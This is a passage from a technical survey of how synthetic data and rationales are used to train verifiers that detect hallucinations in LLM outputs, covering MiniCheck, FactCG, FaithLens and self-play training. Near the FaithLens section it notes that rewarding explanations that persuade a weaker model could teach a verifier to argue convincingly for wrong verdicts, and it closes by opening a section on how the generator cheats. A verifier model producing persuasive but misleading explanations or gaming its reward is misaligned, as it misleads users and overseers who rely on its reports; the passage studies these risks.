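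One article in the dataset covers the 2023 Hollywood strikes. GPT-4's summary of the middle chunk includes the claim that delays dashed hopes for the 2024 box office and could cost $500 million. The dataset labels this claim supported by the middle chunk, but unsupported when certain sentences are removed. It also labels the claim supported by the first chunk, which is debatable because that chunk gives an estimate of $400 million to $600 million in losses but doesn't mention hopes for 2024.

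The two methods produced similar amounts of data:

| | Claim to document | Document to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 7,000 | About 7,000 |
| Different claims | 2,004 | 1,392 |
| Different documents | 1,188 | 4,967 |
| Average document length | 189 words | 164 words |
| Average claim length | 19 words | 12 words |
| Unsupported examples | 42% | 65% |

The researchers added 21,000 ANLI examples that earlier entailment models had got wrong. They trained first on ANLI and the claim-to-document data, then on the document-to-claim data. This worked better than training on all the data at once, possibly because the model finished training on documents written by people. FaithLens later reused the synthetic data.

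### How much the synthetic data helps

*MiniCheck* reports an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how much it contributed. The scores are average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact for the best model, which has 770 million parameters:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| ANLI subset and both synthetic sets | 74.7 |
| Without the claim-to-document set | 72.7 |
| Without the document-to-claim set | 71.5 |
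| ANLI subset only | 59.9 |

Either synthetic set alone gives most of the improvement. Using both gives more, although some of the extra gain may come from having twice as many synthetic examples.

The drop of almost 15 points is partly due to the default threshold of 0.5, which all of these scores use. When the researchers instead tuned the threshold for each dataset on its validation examples, the model trained only on ANLI scored 69.1 and the full model 75.1, so the synthetic data still adds about six points. The other nine points come from making the default threshold work, which helps developers who have no labeled examples to tune it.

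To find out whether such an elaborate procedure was necessary, the researchers also built two simpler datasets of 7,000 examples each. For one, they asked GPT-4 to write a document that supported a claim through several sentences, then edit it so that it no longer did. For the other, GPT-4 inserted errors into accurate summaries by changing up to three or four words. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on 2,000 held-out examples from each of the two full methods.

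The model trained on the altered summaries scored below chance on the claim-to-document examples. It may have learned to look for details in the claim that don't appear in the document. That strategy fails here because a figure such as £1.4 million may be missing from the document even when the claim is supported. But this explanation fits a score near chance better than one below it.

Models trained on either of the full datasets did better. Each was tested on examples from the other method and beat every existing verifier in the comparison, including one trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples. This is good evidence that the full methods teach a model to combine sentences, but weaker evidence that they produce a better verifier for real LLM outputs, because the comparison with simple prompting used only synthetic test examples.

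### How accurate the labels are

Three of the paper's authors checked 40 examples from each synthetic dataset without seeing the labels. They spent about 100 seconds on each example, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus:

| | Claim to document | Document to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the synthetic labels | 80% | 78% |
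| Average accuracy of one annotator | 85% | 88% |

Seventeen of the 80 synthetic labels were wrong. With 40 examples per dataset, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 12 points, so the gap between the labels and a single annotator could be much larger or could disappear. The comparison also slightly favours the annotators, because they were scored against a consensus they helped decide.

It may seem surprising that a dataset with a fifth of its labels wrong can improve a verifier so much. Part of the explanation is that a model can learn past random errors, as TrueTeacher's student seems to have done. Let p be the probability that a claim of some kind is truly supported, and e the share of labels that are wrong. If errors are equally likely on every example, the probability that the label reads "supported" is:

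(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

When e is 0.2, this equals 0.2 + 0.6p. It is above 0.5 exactly when p is above 0.5, so a model that learned these probabilities perfectly would give the same verdicts as one trained on correct labels. But the noise slows learning, because clear cases are labeled "supported" 80% or 20% of the time instead of 100% or 0%.

Many of the wrong labels were also on borderline examples. In one, the claim is that a woman lived with James Ballard and later married him in Spean Bridge. The document mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding. The synthetic label is "supported", and a reader could reasonably assume that they married there too. Training on this example makes a verifier only slightly too lenient.

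Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful, because the verifier learns them as rules.

### Where the construction breaks

Redundancy is the most obvious source of such errors. Suppose the library document also says that a charity paid £700,000 and the council paid the rest. Deleting A2, which gives the council's share as two thirds, then leaves the £1.4 million claim supported, because a reader can still subtract £700,000 from £2.1 million.

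MiniCheck's check could miss this because GPT-4 is given the other facts in the claim, but not the sentences written to support them or the finished document, either of which may contain the same information in another form. Even a low miss rate matters because so many removals don't work. Suppose that 53 of 100 incomplete documents still support the claim and that GPT-4 misses a tenth of those 53. About five mislabeled documents would remain alongside 47 correctly labeled ones, so about 10% of the documents kept as unsupporting would have the wrong label.

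Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, deleted sentences or optional phrases from Wikipedia evidence and asked three people whether the rest was enough to judge the claim. The rest was still enough in 223 of the 1,200 cases where they had deleted a sentence. The deleted sentence was irrelevant in 156 of these cases and repeated information in the other 67. This rate doesn't apply to deletions in general, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases where three verifiers agreed that the evidence was sufficient, agreed that it was insufficient, or disagreed.

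When all three of their verifiers agreed that the remaining evidence was insufficient, people confirmed it in 972 of 1,000 cases, but when all three agreed that it was sufficient, people disagreed in 430 of 1,000. A developer could therefore filter more strictly by keeping an unsupported example only if several models agree that it is unsupported, although this would discard the cases that models find hardest.

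Atanasova and colleagues used a similar filter to build training data for a model, keeping only the deletions that two other models judged to leave insufficient evidence. They also added examples in which an extra sentence from the same article left the label unchanged. On claims that required several Wikipedia articles, this training raised one verifier's macro-F1 at detecting missing evidence from 58.2 to 75.0, measured against the human judgments. Its score on the ordinary test set rose by about one point.

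Background knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose a document says that a charity has its office in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France. Deleting the second statement should make the claim "The charity has its office in the French capital" unsupported, but most readers would still accept it. *Probing Factually Grounded Content Transfer with Factual Ablation* (2022) avoids this in its hand-edited test examples by changing only facts that aren't commonly known. MiniCheck has no such rule. Its GPT-4 check may remove some of these cases, but could do so inconsistently, depending on how much outside knowledge the model uses each time.

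Even careful selection leaves some errors. Qiu and colleagues had people check 250 examples that a program had selected as related to the claim but insufficient to support or contradict it. The checkers found that 10.8% were supported, contradicted, ambiguous or otherwise invalid.

### Following paths through a graph

MiniCheck's document-to-claim method is slow for long documents because GPT-4 has to recheck every fact each time a sentence is removed. Its claims may also be too simple. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems by using a graph to plan each claim before writing it.

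They began by measuring the complexity of existing claims. GPT-4o read each document and extracted triples, which consist of two entities and the relation between them, such as "library – reopened on – 3 March". It then picked out the triples that each claim used. The researchers counted how many of these were connected through shared entities and called this the number of hops. They did this for supported claims from RAGTruth and from MiniCheck's document-to-claim data:

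| Hops in the claim | RAGTruth business descriptions | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth answers | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

Real LLM claims are clearly more complex by this measure. MiniCheck's claims are simpler partly by design, because its summaries have at most 15 words and many subclaims contain only one fact from a summary. But a high hop count doesn't always mean difficult reasoning. "The café sells tea and coffee" has two connected triples, and a reader can check each separately.

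To create more complex claims, Lei and colleagues took the same news text that MiniCheck had used and followed four steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts the document's triples, which form a graph with entities as points and relations as lines.
2. A program selects a path of three or four connected relations.
3. GPT-4o reads the document and writes a short sentence that mentions every entity on the path. This sentence and the original document form a supported example.
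4. A program picks one relation on the path at random, and GPT-4o rewrites the document to remove it. The same sentence and the new document form an unsupported example.

In the library document, one path runs from the local charity to the building work, then to the library and then to 3 March. One claim that follows this path is "A local charity helped to pay for work at a library that reopened on 3 March." If GPT-4o removes the reopening date, the document no longer supports the claim, although it still mentions the charity, the work and the library.

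This requires one GPT-4o call per document to extract the graph, then two for each pair of examples. GPT-4o never judges whether a document supports a claim, which the researchers see as an advantage because the labels don't depend on how well it can judge. It still has to write a faithful claim and remove the relation completely, and no separate step checks that it did either. This matters in an example from GPT-4o's instructions, where the original text says that a species of moth lives in India and that India is the seventh-largest country by area, and the rewritten text leaves out the ranking. A claim that the moth lives in the world's seventh-largest country would then be unsupported, but a reader who knows the ranking might accept it.

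Lei and colleagues built a second dataset from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that require information from several passages. GPT-4o turned each question and its answer into a statement. For HotpotQA, it then removed a relation from some of the documents to create unsupported examples. For MuSiQue, the unsupported examples came from the unanswerable questions already in the collection. This dataset has 14,646 examples, compared with 2,068 in the one built from news text.

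These labels inherit any mistakes in the original questions. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) used an LLM to search for a chain of evidence from each question's passages to its answer. The LLM found none for 2.6% of HotpotQA's training questions and 10.8% of MuSiQue's, though it may have missed a valid chain in some cases. But for HotpotQA, Lei and colleagues kept only the examples where an existing entailment model's prediction differed from the label, which tends to raise the share of wrong labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong before this filtering and the entailment model judged 80% of examples correctly, about 11% of the examples kept would have wrong labels.

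### Whether the graph data helps

The researchers added their data to MiniCheck's and trained three base models. They then removed one or both of the new datasets. The table shows how many points of average balanced accuracy each model lost on LLM-AggreFact, with thresholds chosen separately for each test dataset:

| Base model | Score with all data | Without the news claims | Without the question claims | Without either |
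|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 75.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| DeBERTa | 77.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 76.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.3 |

All three models improved with the new data, but either dataset alone gave DeBERTa most of its improvement. The 2,068 news claims alone brought it within 0.1 points of its score with both datasets. About a third of DeBERTa's gain came from one test dataset, AggreFact-CNN, where its score rose by ten points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

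The gains also depend on the thresholds. At the default of 0.5, DeBERTa scored 75.6, up from 73.1 for the corresponding MiniCheck model, but RoBERTa and Flan-T5 didn't improve. A developer who can't tune the threshold might therefore see no benefit from the extra data.

Verifiers trained on claims from branching paths scored slightly lower, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, than those trained on claims from single chains. Lei and colleagues suggest that a verifier can split a branching claim into simpler parts and check each one separately, so it learns less about connecting them.

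They also tested directly whether verifiers connect the evidence. They took supported claims from WiCE that needed at least two sentences of evidence, then made a second version of each document that lacked some of the necessary sentences. A verifier succeeds on a claim if it accepts the original document and rejects the incomplete one. The middle column below is calculated from the other two:

| Verifier | Right on both documents | Accepted the original | Of those accepted, rejected the incomplete version |
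|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 24.4% | 71% | 34.3% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 24.4% | 45% | 54.0% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 26.5% | 70% | 37.8% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 33.9% | 76% | 44.8% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 28.9% | 78% | 37.0% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 32.3% | 71% | 45.5% |

The DeBERTa version of FactCG improved in every column. The RoBERTa version has the highest figure in the last column, but only because it accepted far fewer claims to begin with, and it was right on both documents no more often than before. Even the best verifier accepted more than half of the claims after necessary evidence was removed from the documents. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, since nobody checked whether the incomplete documents still supported the claims in another way.

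Elaraby and Maheswari (2025), in *SynClaimEval*, tried graph-based claims on longer documents. GPT-4o first summarised each document, then built the graph and the claims from the summary. The researchers made unsupported examples by changing the claim instead of the document, so their experiment tests the use of paths but not the removal of evidence. They trained two models on about 4,000 examples and tested them on FinDVer, a set of claims about long financial reports. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 went from 0.55 to 0.52 or 0.57, depending on the mix of errors. Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 0.66 to 0.61 or 0.62.

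Llama did best when trained on a combination of several kinds of synthetic claim and human-written ANLI examples. Its F1 on FinDVer was 0.65, compared with 0.63 for the synthetic mixture alone and 0.61 for ANLI alone. The combination wasn't tested on Qwen, so it is unclear whether adding ANLI would have prevented Qwen's decline.

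## Generating and filtering rationales

The synthetic examples in *MiniCheck* and FactCG have no rationales. A strong LLM can write them, and a student model trained on them may learn more from each example. But rationales are harder to filter than labels, because a program can compare two labels but can't easily check whether reasoning is sound.

### What a rationale adds to a label

Suppose a student model trains on the claim "The building work took two years and cost £2.1 million" with the label "unsupported". The label doesn't show whether the duration or the cost is wrong, or whether the document leaves one of them out, so the student needs many similar examples before it learns to compare durations. A rationale such as "The document gives nine months of building work" identifies the error.

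Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, measured the benefit with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, as the teacher. PaLM wrote a rationale for each example. The student, T5, then learned two tasks from the same text, with a prefix on the input to indicate whether it should predict the label or write the rationale. Training minimised a weighted sum of the two errors:

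L = L_label + λ × L_rationale

After training, the student can do the label task alone, so the rationales add nothing to its running cost.

On ANLI, a 220-million-parameter student trained with rationales needed only a quarter of the examples to beat the same model trained on all the human labels. Averaged over three student sizes, rationales raised ANLI accuracy by 8% with human labels and 13% with labels from PaLM. Gains were smaller on the other three datasets, which covered simpler entailment, common sense and arithmetic.

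### Reasoning before or after the label

A teacher model can write a rationale by reasoning about the document and claim before choosing a label, or by justifying a label it is given.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both methods in *STaR* to train a model on its own reasoning, but the same choice arises with a separate teacher. Their model first reasoned its way to an answer, and they kept the reasoning only if the answer was correct. The problems the model failed, which were the harder ones, therefore produced no training examples. For those problems, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had never seen the hint. They call this second method rationalization.

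Rationalization keeps the hard examples, but it is risky when some labels are wrong. If the dataset labels the two-year claim "supported", a teacher given that label may write that the document describes lengthy building work and confirms the cost. A teacher that reasons without seeing the label would probably reach the opposite one, and the developer would see from the disagreement that the dataset's label might be wrong.

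Checking the final label filters out bad rationales less effectively for a verifier than for most tasks. Zelikman and colleagues warn that many poor rationales pass this check when there are only two possible answers, because bad reasoning often reaches the right one by luck. Suppose a teacher model reasons soundly on 80% of examples and guesses on the rest. With two possible labels, half of the guesses are right, so 10 of every 90 rationales that pass the check are bad. With five possible labels, 4 of every 84 would be bad.

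### ClearCheck

Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck, an eight-billion-parameter verifier, after finding that MiniCheck 7B did badly on claims that require multi-step reasoning. They trained ClearCheck on 57,000 ANLI examples and 25,200 synthetic ones based on Wikipedia.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, writes the synthetic claims by building a chain of facts. For example, it might start with an article on computers and extract the fact that computers can execute programs. It then generates the question "What is a computer program?", retrieves the article on programs and answers from it. After several rounds, it combines the facts into a claim that the retrieved articles support. To create unsupported examples, the procedure removes some of the articles or changes a detail in the claim.

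The same teacher then writes two responses to each example, one with only an answer and one that reasons first. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, trains on both, and the loss is the average of the two:

L = −½ × [log P(answer | D, c) + log P(reasoning, answer | D, c)]

The finished verifier can therefore respond in either way. Seo and colleagues compared versions of it on ClearFacts, their cleaned test set, using macro-F1:

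| Training examples | Responses in training | Reasons in the test | Answers directly in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI and synthetic | Both kinds | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| ANLI only | Both kinds | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| ANLI and synthetic | Direct answers only | not applicable | 80.9 |

Training on reasoning added 2.9 points even when the verifier answered directly. This agrees with Hsieh and colleagues' result that a student model can learn from rationales without having to write them later. Reasoning during the test did not improve the score further, although it gives a user something to check. With about 1,600 test claims, each score is uncertain by about two points. The verifier trained without reasoning also learned from one response per example instead of two, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

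The synthetic claims helped most where Seo and colleagues intended. Compared with training on ANLI alone, macro-F1 rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, whose claims draw on up to four Wikipedia articles, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats. Macro-F1 barely changed on the datasets from LLM-AggreFact.

Seo and colleagues don't describe any filtering of the teacher's reasoning. FaithLens puts most of its effort there.

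### How FaithLens filters its rationales

Si and colleagues reused FactCG's training data, which includes MiniCheck's synthetic examples and its ANLI subset. They set aside the 16,714 graph-based examples for reinforcement learning. For each of the other 35,554, they gave the document and claim, but not the stored label, to DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a model that reasons before it answers. The model wrote its reasoning, then a short explanation for users, then a verdict.

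Three filters follow. In the formulas, 1{...} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An example is kept only if all three filters equal 1.

The first filter compares the teacher's verdict ŷ with the stored label y:

F_label = 1{ŷ = y}

The second tests the explanation using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words), it is

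PPL = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | everything before it)]

If the label is a single token, this simplifies to 1/P. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and one that is certain of it has a perplexity of 1.

Si and colleagues measured the perplexity of the stored label for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. They measured it once with the teacher's reasoning r in the prompt and once with the explanation e as well. They kept the example if the explanation lowered the perplexity:

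F_exp = 1{PPL(y | D, c, r, e) < PPL(y | D, c, r)}

Here are two possible explanations for why the two-year claim is unsupported, with made-up probabilities:

| Explanation | P(correct label) without it | P(correct label) with it | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The document gives nine months, not two years." | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.25 → 1.09 | Keep |
| "The document confirms the cost of £2.1 million." | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.25 → 1.43 | Discard |

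The second explanation is true but draws attention to the wrong part of the claim. An explanation passes the filter if it lowers perplexity at all, so the filter removes unhelpful explanations but doesn't select especially good ones.

The third filter is meant to keep the data varied. An embedding model turns each document and claim into a list of numbers, so that similar pairs lie close together. A clustering algorithm sorts the pairs into ten groups, and the most central example in each group joins a probe set. Si and colleagues then placed each candidate example s in the prompt as a demonstration and measured whether it lowered the perplexity of the correct label on each probe:

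F_div = 1{number of probes with lower perplexity ≥ K/2}

With K = 10, the filter keeps a candidate that helps on six probes and discards one that helps on four. The size of the change doesn't count, so the filter keeps a candidate even if its six improvements are tiny and its four setbacks are large.

This "diversity" test is loosely named. The filter favours examples that are useful across many kinds of claim. An example of a rare kind of hallucination may help with only one or two of the ten probes, in which case the filter would discard it.

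The filters ran in order, and the cheapest removed the most:

| Filter | Discarded | Share of those it tested | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14,258 | 40% | 21,296 |
| Explanation | 4,363 | 20% | 16,933 |
| Diversity | 5,004 | 30% | 11,929 |

Si and colleagues first trained the student on these 11,929 examples to write the reasoning, explanation and label in that order. They did not filter the examples for reinforcement learning. The total, including those examples, fell from 52,268 to 28,643.

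### What the label filter removes

Si and colleagues call the stored labels "ground truth", but *MiniCheck*'s own manual check found that about a fifth of the synthetic ones were wrong. For the synthetic examples, the filter partly measures whether DeepSeek agrees with GPT-4, whose checks helped set the labels.

Take 1,000 synthetic examples with 79% of the stored labels correct. If DeepSeek is right about 85% of them and its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, the filter does this:

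| | Stored label right | Stored label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek right | 672 kept | 178 discarded |
| DeepSeek wrong | 118 discarded | 32 kept |

The filter reduces the share of wrong labels from 21% to about 5%, but it also discards 118 correctly labeled examples that were hard for DeepSeek. It is less effective if the two models make the same mistakes, which is likely on borderline cases. If DeepSeek accepted 40% of the wrong labels, 11% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

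The discards from ANLI are more puzzling. On the assumptions above, DeepSeek would disagree with about 4,200 of the 14,000 synthetic labels. The remaining 10,000 or so discards would have to come from the roughly 21,500 ANLI examples, so DeepSeek would have rejected nearly half of those labels. These examples had all fooled earlier models, so many are probably hard. The standards also differed, since ANLI's annotators judged what a reader would infer, while DeepSeek's prompt required the document to substantiate everything in the claim. Si and colleagues report only the total number of discards, so the real split could be different.

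The diversity filter was added partly because the label filter may leave too many easy examples. But it can only choose among examples where DeepSeek's answer matched the stored label. Rationalization could recover the others by giving DeepSeek the stored label, but it would also produce confident arguments for the 178 labels that are wrong.

### Rewarding explanations that help another model

After this first stage, FaithLens goes through reinforcement learning on the 16,714 graph-based examples. For each document and claim, it writes seven answers and earns up to three points for each:

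R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

R_pred gives one point for the right verdict, and R_format gives one point for the required layout. R_exp depends on a second model, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no further training, which Si and colleagues call the novice. The novice reads the document, the claim and the explanation, then gives its own verdict. R_exp is 1 if this verdict matches the stored label.

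Three answers about the two-year claim might score as follows:

| Verdict | Explanation | Novice's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | "The document gives nine months, not two years." | Unsupported | 3 |
| Unsupported | "The cost matches the document." | Supported | 2 |
| Supported | "The document describes the work and gives its cost." | Supported | 1 |

The average is 2, so training makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely.

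The novice has to be weak for this to work. On its own, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a macro-F1 of only 56.3, so it often needs the explanation to reach the right verdict. When Si and colleagues replaced it with DeepSeek, the quality score of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that a strong model can ignore a bad explanation and still answer correctly, so the bad explanation still gets a reward.

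Another version rewarded any explanation that lowered the novice's perplexity, as in the second filter. This easier target gave a macro-F1 of 83.9, compared with 86.4 when the novice had to give the correct verdict.

A wrong stored label does extra harm here because it also rewards an explanation that misleads the novice. Si and colleagues skipped filtering at this stage because they considered the graph-based data already verified. But some of these labels are probably wrong, since Lei and colleagues didn't check the documents GPT-4o rewrote.

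### What the ablations show

Si and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and tested each variant on the cleaned versions of the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer. The spread is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, so a lower spread means more even performance across the datasets. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Spread | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
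| FaithLens | 86.4 | 4.6 | 90.4 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 | 86.0 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 | 83.4 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 | 89.3 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 6.7 | 82.3 |
| No first stage | 83.4 | 5.7 | 88.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 6.0 | 83.8 |
| No reward for explanations | 85.7 | 5.1 | 84.7 |
| Labels only, all 52,268 examples | 79.1 | 6.1 | none |

The tests have about 1,200 claims in total, so each average is uncertain by roughly two points. The 5.2-point gain from filtering is convincing, but the 0.6 points from the explanation filter could be chance. That filter more clearly affects the explanations themselves. Removing the diversity filter mainly made the scores less even.

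Unfiltered rationales may be worse than none. The version that went straight to reinforcement learning scored 83.4, while the version first trained on all the unfiltered rationales scored 81.2. One possible reason is that Si and colleagues' training formula puts the stored label after the teacher's reasoning. Without the label filter, up to 40% of the examples could then contain reasoning for one verdict followed by the opposite label. If so, the difference in scores reflects the harm of contradictory examples more than the benefit of careful selection.

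The recipe also works on other models. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 73.3 to 83.4 and Qwen2.5-7B from 73.9 to 84.9.

### How the student passed its teacher

DeepSeek-V3.2-Think scored 84.4 on the same tests, two points below the student model trained on its reasoning. The student scored only 82.6 before reinforcement learning, so imitation alone doesn't explain its lead.

In the second stage, the student model no longer trained on DeepSeek's output but on labels produced without DeepSeek. Those labels follow mostly from how Lei and colleagues built the examples, so they could correct the student where DeepSeek's output would have led it to a wrong answer. The label filter had already removed any DeepSeek reasoning that contradicted the stored label.

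About 60% of FaithLens's total lead over DeepSeek comes from one dataset, LFQA, which has long answers to everyday questions. FaithLens scored 92.1 on it and DeepSeek scored 77.4. Over the other eleven datasets, FaithLens leads by only 0.9 points on average, and it trails DeepSeek on three of them.

LFQA scores seem to depend on knowing how strictly to judge. In Seo and colleagues' tests, adding nine worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its LFQA score from 75.0 to 90.0. DeepSeek had no such examples, so the student may have learned the expected standard more than how to reason better. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as DeepSeek's average fell to 82.2 when Si and colleagues also asked it for an explanation.

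### Hidden reasoning limits the choice of teacher

Si and colleagues chose DeepSeek partly because its reasoning is visible. OpenAI's o3 and some other commercial models reason before answering but don't reveal their full reasoning, so a student model can't train on it.

The reasoning matters a great deal to this method. The researchers trained three versions of the student on the filtered data, without reinforcement learning:

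| What the student learned to write before the label | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and explanation | 82.6 |
| Reasoning only | 81.2 |
| Explanation only | 75.8 |

A teacher that supplies only its conclusions and a short explanation would therefore be a poor substitute for one that shows its full reasoning. The lack of access to o3's reasoning mattered little, since o3 scored 82.1 on the tests, below DeepSeek. But GPT-5.2, whose reasoning was also unavailable, scored 86.1. A developer could still ask a closed model to include a step-by-step argument in its answer, but that argument may leave out steps from the hidden reasoning.

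FaithLens also has to write its reasoning every time it checks a claim, which makes it slower than a verifier of the same size that outputs only a label. ClearCheck avoids this because it was also trained to answer directly. Si and colleagues didn't try that kind of mixed training.

### Whether the explanations explain

The novice test measures whether an explanation leads another model to the stored label. An explanation that says only "The claim is not supported by the document" could pass if the novice accepts it, although it contains no evidence. FaithLens's published examples do cite evidence, but they also state the conclusion. In one, the claim is that both the Lanham Act and the FTC Act prohibit deceptive advertising. The explanation says that the document never mentions the Lanham Act, then calls the claim "not fully substantiated", a phrase that could by itself lead the novice to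 the right verdict.

An explanation can also be accurate without being the reason for the verdict. FaithLens writes its longer reasoning first, and the table above suggests that the verdict depends mostly on this reasoning. The explanation may only describe a decision that the model has already reached in another way. One test would be to alter the reasoning or the explanation and see whether the verdict changes, but Si and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

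The evidence concerns how useful the explanations seem to a reader. GPT-4.1 rated them for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and FaithLens averaged 90.4, compared with 84.1 for GPT-4o and 94.4 for GPT-5.2. FaithLens's average was the same when GPT-5-mini was the judge. GPT-4.1 was not neutral about its own explanations, though, giving them 99.8 for readability, while GPT-5-mini gave them 95.3. The judges were also told to score explanations higher on informativeness for including more detail than was needed to justify the verdict, which favours longer explanations.

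Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples, ten from each dataset, and decided by majority vote:

| | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

FaithLens clearly leads on the first two. But GPT-4o was one of the weaker models in GPT-4.1's ratings, and Si and colleagues didn't ask people to compare FaithLens with any of the stronger ones.

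GPT-4.1 also rated explanations only where the verdict was correct. A user most needs a good explanation when the verifier is wrong, because the explanation may reveal the mistake. Training that rewards persuading a novice could make mistakes harder to spot, since the verifier may also learn to argue convincingly for wrong verdicts.

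## Training the generator against the verifier

Every dataset described so far was complete before training began. The verifier improves during training, but the errors it is trained to find stay the same, so more and more of them become too easy for it to learn from.

In reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to the same question, the reason is simple arithmetic. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, a paper on verifiers that also diagnose errors, give the usual formula for how strongly training reinforces answer i:

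A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every A_i is 0 and the example has no effect on training.

Suppose the verifier catches an error with probability q each time. The probability that all eight answers agree is then q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is under 1% when q is 0.5, 43% when q is 0.9, and 92% when q is 0.99. If the verifier catches an error 99% of the time, it therefore learns from that error in only about one group out of 13.

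### One model in two roles

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, deal with this by training the generator as well. Two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main experiment, play against each other:

1. The base model checks responses from RAGTruth, reasoning step by step before it lists any hallucinated words. The researchers keep the reasoning that agrees with the human labels and fine-tune the model on it. This is called rejection sampling, and it produces the first verifier.
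2. A second copy, the generator, receives questions and passages from HotpotQA and a prompt asking for a "plausible but incorrect answer". The verifier reads each answer ten times, and reinforcement learning rewards the generator for errors that the verifier sometimes misses.
3. The improved generator writes a new set of hallucinated answers. The researchers keep those that earn a positive reward and add faithful answers written by the base model.
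4. The verifier trains on this mixture by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.
5. The next round starts again from step 2 with the stronger verifier.

Yang and colleagues create the faithful examples by having the base model answer from the passages, then filtering the results against HotpotQA's correct answers. Those correct answers are very short, so using them directly as the faithful examples would recreate the length cue in HaluEval.

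Other cues may remain, because the hallucinated answers come from a specially trained generator and the faithful ones from the original model. The experiments don't include a claim-only test. *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game with claims about images and controls the wording more tightly. Its generator writes a true claim, then a false version of it, and gets a higher reward if the two differ by only a few words. But the labels depend entirely on the generator having followed its instructions.

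### Rewarding errors that are hard but possible to catch

Let s be the share of the ten readings in which the verifier catches the error. The generator's reward is:

r = 0 if s = 0, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The generator gets no reward for an error that the verifier never catches, because the error may be impossible to detect or may not be an error at all. *Absolute Zero* (2025), which trains a model on programming puzzles that the model writes itself, applies the same rule to puzzles that the model never solves.

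Ten readings give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If the verifier catches an error 10% of the time on average, all ten readings will miss it in 35% of cases, and the generator will then get 0 instead of about 0.9. For a true success rate p, the average reward is:

R(p) = (1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Success rate | Reward if s equals this rate | Average reward if this is the true rate |
|---|---|---|
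| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

R(p) is highest when p is about 0.23, so the generator gets the most reward for errors that the verifier catches roughly one time in four, although the formula seems to put the peak at one in ten. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), in which one model both plants and fixes software bugs, derives a target of around 0.2 for a similar reward with eight attempts.

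The exact shape of the reward may not matter much. In the same software experiments, a reward based only on whether the bug was valid did almost as well as one that also used the success rate. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) moved the reward's peak to a success rate of 0.5, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

Success rate also doesn't measure how much an example teaches, which can differ between equally hard examples. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a generator when training on its task would push the model in the same direction as training on a small set of trusted problems. Compared with *Absolute Zero*'s reward, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics. A version for verifiers would need some trusted faithfulness labels, and nobody seems to have tried it.

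### How the generator cheats

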